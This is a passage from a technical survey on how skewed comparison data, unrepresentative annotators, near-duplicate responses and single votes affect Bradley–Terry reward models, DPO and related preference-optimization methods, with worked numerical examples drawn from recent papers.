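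Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, apply a correction of this kind to a comparison of chatbots called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. Each person talked to two anonymous models at once and chose between them. They estimated how preferences vary with age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Rankings varied most with age. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political ones. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, while in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

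These shifts are large enough that a sample of mostly young annotators would produce a different winner. But participants chose their own topics, so part of the gap between age groups may come from what people asked about rather than what they like in an answer. Census weights also cannot correct for differences between people who sign up for online studies and others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

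### What preference datasets contain

Public preference datasets vary greatly in makeup. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset and compared it with two older ones: PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The table also includes HelpSteer3-Preference and HUMAINE.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Source of the responses | Annotators per item |
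|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | A few early models | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 21 models | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in 5 countries | 233,319 | Answers prompted to differ, plus a default Llama answer | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 in 77 countries or regions | 40,476 | 17 models | 3 to 5, with 3 kept |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in 2 countries | About 24,000 | 28 models | 1 |

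The 115 people who annotated HH-RLHF made about 1,470 comparisons each on average, compared with 18 in PRISM, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the data. HelpSteer3-Preference is less international than it looks, because 85% of the annotators for its general-purpose part, which makes up 46% of the samples, live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. For the coding part, which makes up another 22% of the samples, the largest shares of annotators are from the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). The preferences for coding and general prompts therefore come from different populations, and correcting the balance of topics would also change the mix of annotators.

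Topics and styles are just as uneven. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected real users' questions to GPT-4 and kept the 26,070 that allow many good answers. Of these, 58% asked for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming, with some overlap between categories. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents many repeated or nearly identical prompts, within and across months, on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares the traits that distinguish responses in different datasets. Structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons in general arena data, 47% in the MultiPref dataset and 20% in PRISM. Arena votes therefore contain far more evidence about whether people like bullet points, but they come from whoever happens to visit the site.

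Near-duplicate responses are common, although their number is disputed. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of 25 models for each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one prompt exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway. In their tests, between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but a similarity score above 0.8 is a poor way to count duplicates.

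Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If a developer paired these responses at random, both would use the river metaphor in 72% of pairs, and annotators would mostly be judging differences in wording. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case.

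Some views hardly appear among the responses. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and checked which values the answers reflected. Averaged over the models, a set of four responses included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that stressed economic and physical security 30% of the time. Yet in a survey of 15,000 people across five countries, many preferred such answers to the more secular and individualist ones that the models usually gave. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. This makes μ less like the model's ordinary behaviour, but the change is worthwhile because it adds comparisons that would otherwise be missing, and comparing some pairs more often than others doesn't change the preference probabilities.

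Even densely labelled datasets give imprecise estimates of the preference on a single example. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 annotations per example, far more than usual, but the standard error for a true preference rate of 60% is still about 10 percentage points. With three annotations, it is 28 points.

### Three meanings of robustness

A claim that a method is "robust to skew" can mean several things, and a method can satisfy one meaning while failing another. Let F(P, μ) stand for a method's population optimum, given the preference table P and the sampling distribution μ. The method has *invariance* if

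$$F(P, \mu) = F(P, \mu') \quad \text{for all } \mu, \mu' \text{ with full support.}$$

Full support means that every response has some chance of appearing, so every pair turns up eventually. The Borda rule is not invariant. In the running example, response 1's score minus response 2's is 0.1 − 0.4μ(3), so response 1 leads if μ produces response 3 less than a quarter of the time, and response 2 leads if μ produces it more often. A rule that picks the Condorcet winner is invariant whenever one exists, because unlimited data reveal every entry whatever the frequencies. Invariance is not enough on its own, because a model that ignored the data and always gave response 3 would also be invariant.

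*Bounded sensitivity* means that a small change in sampling causes only a small change in the output. Borda scores have this property, since moving 1% of μ's probability from one response to another changes each score by at most 0.01. But the leader can change abruptly, as it does when μ(3) crosses a quarter. A claim of bounded sensitivity therefore has to specify which output it covers.

Procaccia and colleagues define a version of bounded sensitivity for near-duplicates. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ. The two near-duplicates must also receive rewards within δ of each other. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry reward fitting violates this condition, and modify the fitting to satisfy it by giving less weight to responses with close neighbours.

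Invariance does not guarantee bounded sensitivity. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models and two groups of users, which works the same way for three responses. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with probability 0.8. The same holds among Spanish speakers, except that model 3 beats model 1 with probability 0.8, which creates a cycle. A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among the models that no other choice beats on average. It depends only on the preference table, so it is invariant to μ. But reducing the share of English speakers from 51% to 49% moves about half the probability, because the lottery goes from always picking model 1 to picking models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

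Near-duplicates can cause similar jumps. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response do not disturb a maximal lottery, but a near-duplicate can, however close it is. If 51% of people preferred a paraphrase of response 1 to the original, and it did equally well against the other responses, the paraphrase would take all of the original's probability. That hardly matters if the two mean the same thing, but it would matter for any measure that compares exact texts.

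*Worst-case performance* allows the answer to depend on the sample and asks for a minimum level of quality. Someone first states a set 𝒫 of preference tables that might be the true one, for example the tables for every possible mixture of the two language groups. The value of a policy π is its lowest win rate over the set, against whichever opponent does best:

$$V(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \min_{y'} \; P(\pi \succ y').$$

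In the example, always choosing model 1 has a value of only 0.2, because Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it 80% of the time. The best policy chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third, and its win rate never falls below 0.4. It includes model 2 because model 2 beats model 3, the only model that ever beats model 1. No policy can guarantee a win rate above 0.5, because its opponent could be an identical policy.

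Khalaf and colleagues applied the same idea to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), split into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the worst-case version spread its choices over four models and raised the lowest win rate. The guarantee applies to the real population only if the stated set includes it. Enlarging the set can lower the value but never raise it.

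### Label noise and new prompts

Robustness to label noise concerns votes that do not match the voter's opinion. If the error rate ε is known, inverting the formula for random errors turns an observed 0.58 at ε = 0.1 back into 0.6. Applied to the biased sample of the two groups, where all votes were sincere, the same correction treats disagreement as error and turns 0.42 into 0.40, further from the true 0.6.

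Protection against skew can increase the damage from label noise. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard form of worst-case training, which minimizes the loss on the worst distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training data. That distribution gives exponentially more weight to records with a high loss. Mislabelled records often have a high loss because they contradict what the model has learned from the others, so a few of them can dominate the training.

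Generalizing to new prompts is another problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model must generalize beyond the responses, prompts and annotators in its data. Invariance to μ covers only how often each possible response to a given prompt appears. A method could recover the whole table for every prompt in HelpSteer3-Preference and still fail on coding questions in French, because the dataset's coding prompts are all in English.

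### Testing a method by resampling

A simulation can test a claim of robustness directly because the experimenter chooses the true preference table. The experimenter draws pairs of responses from several sampling distributions, generates each vote with the probability in the table, and runs the method separately on each dataset. If the estimated tables or policies differ more across sampling distributions than across repeated draws from the same one, the method depends on the sampling distribution.

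To see what such a test can reveal, suppose each dataset in the running example has 10,000 comparisons, with both responses drawn independently from μ.

| Shares of responses 1 / 2 / 3 in μ | Comparisons of 1 with 2 | Standard error of that entry | Borda scores of 1 / 2 | Borda leader | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33% | 2,222 | 0.010 | 0.567 / 0.600 | Response 2 | Response 1 |
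| 40 / 40 / 20% | 3,200 | 0.009 | 0.560 / 0.540 | Response 1 | Response 1 |
| 10 / 10 / 80% | 200 | 0.035 | 0.590 / 0.810 | Response 2 | Response 1 |

All three datasets give a usable estimate of the entry for response 1 against response 2, although the estimate from the last is much noisier. The first two rows have different Borda leaders, and no amount of extra data would remove the difference. Comparing only the estimated tables would not reveal this, so the test must also compare the resulting policies.

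The other kinds of skew need their own versions of the test. The experimenter can imitate unrepresentative annotators by keeping μ fixed and drawing voters from the wrong mixture of groups. A method that sees only anonymous votes should fail, and if it appears to succeed, the setup is probably leaking information about the groups. The experimenter can imitate a gap by deleting every comparison of responses 1 and 3, then checking what preference the method infers between them.

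Two published experiments come close to this design. Procaccia and colleagues had language models write and judge answers to a single prompt, then built a second dataset with extra near-duplicates. Between the two datasets, the rewards from standard fitting changed considerably more than those from their weighted method.

Zhang and colleagues kept the PRISM prompts and an automated judge fixed and changed only the source of the responses. The judge always preferred whichever response better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 models, fine-tuned models beat the original model on that value little more often than chance. When the responses came from a single model asked to vary them, the win rates rose to between 70% and 90%. The methods tested included DPO. The experiment is good evidence that missing comparisons can make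 training fail, but it could not test whether a method recovers 60:40 splits, because a judge with one fixed preference doesn't produce them.

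## When skewed comparisons still give the right probabilities

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to skewed comparisons, where some pairs appear far more often than others, can still recover the preference table exactly if the table follows the model, the comparisons are unlimited and every pair appears at least occasionally. Pukdee and colleagues show why by rewriting the Bradley–Terry loss pair by pair.

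### Why the frequencies cancel

For a given prompt, let D(y, y′) be the share of records in which y wins and y′ loses. Pukdee and colleagues define the *conditional preference distribution* as

$$\omega(y \succ y') = \frac{D(y,y')}{D(y,y') + D(y',y)}.$$

The win rate of y in the records that compare it with y′ matches the population's preference table only if the annotators are representative.

The denominator, w(y, y′), is the share of records that compare the two responses, whichever wins. Let q = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) be the fitted probability that y beats y′. The Bradley–Terry loss adds −log q for each record that y wins and −log(1 − q) for each record that it loses. Grouping the records by pair gives

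$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\,\big[\omega \log q + (1-\omega)\log(1-q)\big] + \text{constant},$$

where the constant comes from records that compare a response with itself. Adding and subtracting the same expression with ω in place of q turns this into

$$\mathcal{L} = C + \sum_{\{y,y'\}} w(y,y')\left[\omega \log\frac{\omega}{q} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-q}\right].$$

The bracket is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded win rate and the fitted one, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. C does not depend on the scores, so if a set of scores matches every recorded win rate, all the divergences are zero and the loss is as low as it can be. The weights multiply these zeros, so the same scores minimize the loss however often each pair appears.

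The running example would qualify if response 1 beat response 3 with probability 0.931 instead of 0.6, because scores of 2.60, 2.20 and 0 would then reproduce the whole table. A fit that wrongly predicted 0.5 for response 1 against response 2 would have a divergence of 0.020 on that pair. This would raise the loss by 0.0067 if the pair made up a third of the records, and by 0.0002 if it made up 1%. Unlimited data would correct the mistake in both cases, but in a small dataset the smaller increase would be hard to tell from noise. With the original table, no scores can make every divergence zero, so the weights determine which entries the fit gets wrong.

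DPO's loss is a Bradley–Terry loss, so the result also applies to DPO if the language model can represent the right scores. Even then, convergence can be slow. In a simulation with a preference table that followed the Bradley–Terry model, Pukdee and colleagues found that the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons and 2.8 points with 131,072. Sampling error alone should fall about 32-fold over that range, so training their small neural network probably introduced much of the remaining error.

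### Which tables qualify

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the recorded win rates fit Bradley–Terry exactly when there is a positive number h(y) for each response such that

$$\frac{D(y,y')}{D(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every pair in the data. This restates the rule that odds multiply along a chain, with h(y) equal to e raised to the response's score.

One way to guarantee such a table is to draw each winner from one distribution, p₊, and each loser independently from another, p₋. The score is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer can do this by taking all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. But nobody has compared the responses in such a dataset, so the score measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write each response. A response that both models write equally often gets a score of zero, even if people love it.

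In data labelled by people, winners and losers are usually not independent, even if the table fits Bradley–Terry perfectly, as any table for two responses does. Suppose μ produces two responses equally often, and one beats the other 90% of the time. Counting the records that pair a response with itself, the better response makes up 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers. If winners and losers were independent, the odds of the better response beating the other would be (0.7 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 5.4 to one, but the true odds are nine to one.

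Independence is therefore sufficient but not necessary. For the converse, Pukdee and colleagues prove only that every Bradley–Terry table could also have come from *some* dataset with independent winners and losers. They suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, such as when an annotator writes the winner by editing the loser. That seems reasonable, but dependence alone doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

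### Pairs that nobody compared

The guarantee covers only pairs that appear in the data. For any other pair, the model adds up score differences along a chain of comparisons. In the modified example, comparing response 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 is enough to infer the correct probability of 0.931 for response 1 against 3. If no chain links two responses, the data don't determine their order. For example, if the data compare only response 1 with 2 and response 3 with 4, adding ten points to the scores of both 3 and 4 would not change the loss.

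Most datasets lie somewhere between these cases, and Pukdee and colleagues measure how well the comparisons link the responses with a number called *connectivity*:

$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{Q}(f - g)}.$$

Here f and g are any two candidate sets of scores, Δf is the difference between the scores f gives the two responses in a compared pair, and Q is the distribution of responses used to judge the fit. The numerator measures how much f and g disagree about the pairs in the data, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the responses in Q. If λ is close to zero, two sets of scores can fit the data almost equally well and still disagree widely about the responses in Q.

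For three responses that count equally, λ works out as follows.

| Share of comparisons: 1 with 2 / 2 with 3 / 1 with 3 | Connectivity λ |
|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33% | 3 |
| 50 / 50 / 0% | 1.5 |
| 99 / 1 / 0% | 0.045 |
| 100 / 0 / 0% | 0 |

The missing comparison in the second row only halves the connectivity, while the lopsided chain in the third row cuts it by a factor of 67. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the score gaps is at most a constant times

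$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\text{complexity of the model} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where n is the number of comparisons. The square root means that a dataset with half the connectivity needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Skewed frequencies leave the final answer unchanged, but they can make it much more expensive to reach.

The *margin* of a pair is the true gap between its scores. An estimate ranks the pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the margin, so the share of correctly ranked pairs is at least

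$$\max_{k>0}\left[\Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) - \frac{\text{constant} \times \text{complexity}}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where the complexity term now includes the sampling error. Wide margins make ranking easier, but not the estimation of probabilities. Gaps of five and seven points correspond to win rates of 0.993 and 0.999, so it takes many votes to tell them apart.

In simulations with 16 responses, spreading the scores evenly without changing their order improved the ranking, mostly when there were few comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues also varied the quality of the losing responses. Very good and very bad losers lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. But high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

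They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
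| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP outperformed the two datasets that emphasise safety despite its smaller margins, probably because its comparisons had more in common with the test. But PKU-SafeRLHF did as well as HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences.

### Small errors in strong preferences

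Inferring a preference from a chain of comparisons can greatly magnify an error in one of them. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) study three responses, i, j and k, where the data compare i with k and k with j. Multiplying the odds that i beats k by the odds that k beats j gives the odds that i beats j.

Suppose P(k ≻ j) is 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. If the learned P(i ≻ k) is 0.9999, or odds of 9,999 to 1, the product of the two odds is about 204, so i beats j with probability 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96, but their formula gives 0.995.) If the learned P(i ≻ k) is instead 0.9801, about two percentage points lower, its odds are only about 49 to 1. The product is then about 1, and the inferred probability that i beats j falls by nearly 50 percentage points, to 0.50.

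Ordinary sampling error is enough to cause this. Suppose 100 people compare i with k. The inferred probability that i beats j is 0.50 if i wins 98 times, 0.67 if i wins 99 times, and 1 if i wins all 100.

A small change in one link changes the inferred entry a lot only when both links are strong and point in opposite directions. In the modified running example, both links favour the earlier response, and lowering response 2's win rate over response 3 from 0.90 to 0.89 moves the inferred entry by less than a percentage point. Xu and Kankanhalli calculate that, across all possible values of the two links, a small change in one of them is more than doubled in about 7% of cases and multiplied more than tenfold in 0.3%. Preference data may contain more of these sensitive cases, because terrible responses lose to almost everything, and two good responses that people have compared only with a terrible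 one form this kind of chain.

### Coverage of what the model may say

Even perfect estimates for every compared pair do not determine a policy. Suppose there are three responses, the data compare only responses 1 and 2, the reference policy gives all three equal probability, and β = 1. DPO's loss is lowest when response 1 is 1.5 times as probable as response 2. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 achieve this, and so do 0.06, 0.04 and 0.9. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a policy that minimises the DPO loss can divide probability among the unseen responses in any way.

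Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy π with the coefficient

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the responses people compared. If the fitted score gaps have a root-mean-square error of ε on pairs from the reference policy, their average error is at most ε√𝒞 when one response comes from another policy π. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy produces once in 1,000 tries has a 𝒞 of 1,000, so the average error could be about 32 times ε. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy is only 6.9, because that measure grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that the usual penalty on this divergence is too weak to keep a model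 near responses whose scores are reliable.

Their method, χ² preference optimization (χPO), adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in direct proportion to 𝒞. In practice, this takes one change to DPO. Where DPO uses the score β log z, with z = π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z),$$

and also caps the gap between two scores. Suppose a rare response scores one point higher than a response whose probability has not changed, and β = 0.1. DPO multiplies the rare response's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under χPO, z + log z has to rise by ten, so the probability grows by a factor of 8.8.

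Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a 1-in-2,000 chance of being sampled. The fourth response makes up the rest and has a reward of 0. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, neither rare response appears about one time in seven. The data then contain no evidence about which of them is good.

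With mistaken scores, DPO at β = 0.05 gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, for an average reward of 0.02. With the same scores and β, χPO gives the safe response more than 99% of the time, for an average of 0.50. DPO's poor result is partly due to tuning, since β = 0.15 would raise its average to 0.47. But Huang and colleagues show that, even with the best β for each method, DPO approaches the safe response's reward far more slowly than χPO as the data grow.

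In general, χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. χPO's guarantee requires Bradley–Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for every preference table. The guarantee also weakens when a developer reuses an old dataset, because the relevant ratio is then π/μ rather than π/π_ref. χPO does not estimate the preference table better than DPO. In the four-response example, both start from the same wrong scores, but χPO acts on them more cautiously.

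### One vote per pair

These results describe what happens as votes accumulate, but many datasets record only one vote per pair. If one person compares two responses and picks the first, its recorded win rate is 100%, even if only 60% of people would agree. That vote adds log(1 + e^(−gap)) to DPO's loss, where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Widening the gap always lowers this term, from 0.13 at a gap of two to 0.007 at five and 0.00005 at ten.

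Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the gaps then grow without limit if no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. This happens for every positive β, though a larger β slows the growth. In the limit, every losing response has zero probability, while the winning responses need only have some probability above zero. A model can therefore reach the lowest loss while almost never giving the answers that people chose.

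Fisch and colleagues use a deliberately crude model, which treats a response as a bag of words and ignores their order, to show where DPO can move probability. If "the answer is yes" beats "the answer is no", DPO raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "no". With continued training, "yes" becomes so probable that "yes yes yes yes" is far more probable than "the answer is yes".

Giving each response its own parameter is an extreme assumption. The judges that Li and colleagues trained on single votes learned percentages reasonably well, because a vote for one response could offset a vote against a similar one. Large language models also share parameters between similar responses, but they have enough parameters to memorise individual votes, so which case they resemble more depends on how long they are trained.

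Fisch and colleagues respond by training a separate reward model and making the language model copy its score gaps. For a pair y and y′, their *distillation loss* is

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \big[s(x,y) - s(x,y')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where r is the reward model's score and s is DPO's score for the language model. The target is a finite number, so the gap stops growing once it reaches the target. The pairs also need no human labels, so a developer can generate more responses and score them. Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss gives the same policy as RLHF with the same reward model, provided that every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing.

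Developers still have to train the reward model on the same votes, and without regularisation or early stopping, single votes would push its scores towards infinity too. But developers can control a reward model more easily, and can train several to see where their scores differ. A cautious version of the method uses several reward models and matches whichever is easiest to match, while a further penalty keeps the language model near the reference policy.

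One experiment compared distillation with DPO and IPO on summaries of online posts, with a reward model acting as the judge. The 30,000 pairs were chosen so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20% to 80% of them. The judge's labels stayed the same throughout, so only the selection of pairs was skewed. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO when the data were unbiased, and significantly better when length and quality were misleadingly linked. This selection would not have affected a model with unlimited data and the right scores, so the experiment shows how much such skew can hurt when data are limited.

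### Data quality in DPO

Frequencies that don't affect the optimum do affect how fast DPO moves towards it. Kim, Bai and colleagues show that a small training step changes a response's log-probability roughly in proportion to

$$\text{frequency in the data} \times (\text{actual win rate} - \text{predicted win rate}).$$

A good response that appears rarely therefore gains probability slowly, and a response that never appears gets no direct signal. The formula treats responses separately, but in a language model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, the winner became more probable, and so did another response with a similar meaning. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the winners became less probable. They attribute this partly to similar responses having opposing effects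 on one another during training.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the winning or losing response in a pair matters more. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt by quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of them. Their main measure was the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by another language model. The model scored 12.7 before DPO. With prompts from UltraFeedback and the worst response as the loser, raising the winner from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response as the winner, the score varied only from 33.6 to 36.5 as the loser changed.

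When Pan and colleagues kept the winners fixed and widened the quality gap by choosing worse losers, the score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while better winners with a similar gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. This supports their advice to spend effort on finding good winners. It is weaker evidence about recovering preferences, because a dataset that always pairs the best response with the worst contains almost no information about how people choose between responses of similar quality.

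Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. Pan and colleagues derive that DPO's best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of winners and losers. They present this as valid whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. But the derivation assumes that winners and losers are independent, and Pukdee and colleagues show that such data always fit Bradley–Terry. For two responses with a true 90:10 split, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the formula makes the better response 5.4 times as probable as the other, while DPO would make it nine times as probable.

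The source of the losers (the rejected responses) may matter more than their quality. Pan and colleagues mixed in losers written by the model being trained. With a 10% share of these, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the winners were good, a larger gain than any they got by changing the quality of the losers. With poor winners, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. The improvement is consistent with DPO benefiting from comparisons that cover the model's own output, although the experiment did not measure coverage directly.

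## Why Bradley–Terry rewards and DPO depend on which pairs were compared

Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting rewards depend on the sampling distribution μ unless the preference table follows the Bradley–Terry model. Two developers could therefore collect unlimited honest votes from the same population and still train models that rank responses in opposite orders, because the responses people judged were written by different models.

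### What the fit has to match

The proof starts from a condition that every best fit satisfies. A comparison that y wins pushes its score up, and one that it loses pushes its score down. The push is stronger when the result was more surprising under the current scores. At the optimum the pushes on each response cancel, which gives

$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

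The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The fit has to reproduce each response's average win rate, but its predicted win rates against individual opponents can be wrong as long as the errors cancel.

Suppose the best fit mispredicts the preference between y and y′. Its errors on y's comparisons still cancel when each is weighted by the sampling probability of the other response. If we halve the sampling probability of every response except y′ and give the freed probability to y′, the error on this pair gets more weight relative to the others, and the errors no longer cancel. The old rewards are therefore not the best fit for the new distribution.

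In the running example, when μ produces the three responses equally often, the best fit gives response 1 a 0.46 probability of beating response 2, but the true probability is 0.6. Suppose the sample then shifts towards response 2, as in the proof, so that response 2 makes up two thirds of it and the other responses a sixth each. Response 1's true average win rate is now 0.583, but the rewards fitted to the original sample predict 0.515.

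Solving the conditions for several sampling distributions gives the following fits.

| Shares of responses 1 / 2 / 3 in μ | 1 beats 2 | 1 beats 3 | 2 beats 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 | Response 2 |
| 45 / 45 / 10% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.73 | Response 1 |
| 10 / 10 / 80% | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Response 2 |
| **True table** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.90** | |

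These fits assume unlimited data, so the differences between them are not due to noise. The Bradley–Terry model cannot produce the odds in the true table, and the sampling distribution determines how the error is divided among the entries. With three responses, the size of the error on a pair multiplied by how often the pair appears is the same for all three pairs. Under equal sampling, every entry is off by 0.136. In the second row, the pair 1–2 appears 4.5 times as often as each of the others, and its error is 4.5 times smaller (0.038 against 0.173). In the last row, that pair is the rarest, and the fit predicts that response 2 is preferred 76% of the time, when response 1 is actually preferred 60% of the time.

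DPO can turn these shifts into large differences in behaviour. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that is uniform over the three responses, a model trained on the equal sample outputs response 2 about 81% of the time, while one trained on the 45/45/10 sample outputs response 1 about 92% of the time.

Munos and colleagues point out that this complicates repeated rounds of training. The updated model writes the responses for the next round, so the data distribution shifts and the developer has to relearn the reward model. In the running example with β = 1, the equal sample produces a model that gives the three responses with probabilities 0.40, 0.46 and 0.14. If that model writes the next set of responses, response 3 makes up only 14% of them, and the next fit ranks response 1 first, even though the population's preferences have not changed.

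### Why the ranking follows the Borda scores

The same condition explains the order of the fitted rewards. Take a response with score t and let

$$f(t) = \sum_{z} \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(t - r(z)\big)$$

be its predicted average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so f always increases with t. The condition for the best fit is that f(r(y)) equals the Borda score of y, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. This extends the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues from uniformly random pairs to any sampling distribution.

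Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, and several later authors restated it. Most of them assumed that the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which case the sampling distribution affects the Borda scores but not their order.

The argument also requires that both responses in each pair be drawn independently from μ. If a developer pairs responses in some other way, the fit still matches each response's total number of wins. But some responses may have been compared with stronger alternatives than others, so the rewards need not follow the Borda order.

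Near-duplicates change the fitted rewards in the same way. The two paraphrases that made response 1 the Borda leader also raise its fitted probability of beating response 2 from 0.46 to 0.52. Procaccia and colleagues define *exact independence of clones* as the requirement that an exact copy receive the same reward as the original and leave all other rewards unchanged. They consider this guarantee very weak because language models seldom repeat a long answer word for word. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer can often find and merge exact copies before training, but that an answer with a synonym or a reordered explanation is harder to catch.

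### Measuring how far a table is from Bradley–Terry

The size of the problem depends on how badly the table violates the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this by adding up log-odds around a triangle of responses:

$$\text{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3) = \ell(y_1,y_2) + \ell(y_2,y_3) + \ell(y_3,y_1), \qquad \ell(y,y') = \log\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}.$$

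Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds are differences in scores, so they sum to zero around any triangle. In the running example the log-odds are 0.405, 2.197 and −0.405, so their sum, called the curl, is 2.197, even though the majorities do not form a cycle. *Triangle-curl* is the average of the squared curl over three independent draws from μ, and it is zero exactly when the table follows Bradley–Terry.

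Wills and colleagues use triangle-curl to split DPO's loss into parts. A language model can miss the lowest possible loss because it is too small to express the right scores, because no scores could reproduce the table, or because it has seen too little data. Their upper bounds have a separate term for each cause. They prove that a larger network can make the first term arbitrarily small, but network size doesn't affect the second, which depends on triangle-curl. Under extra assumptions that bound the preferences and scores, they also prove a lower bound proportional to triangle-curl, so the shortfall is not just an artifact of the upper bounds.

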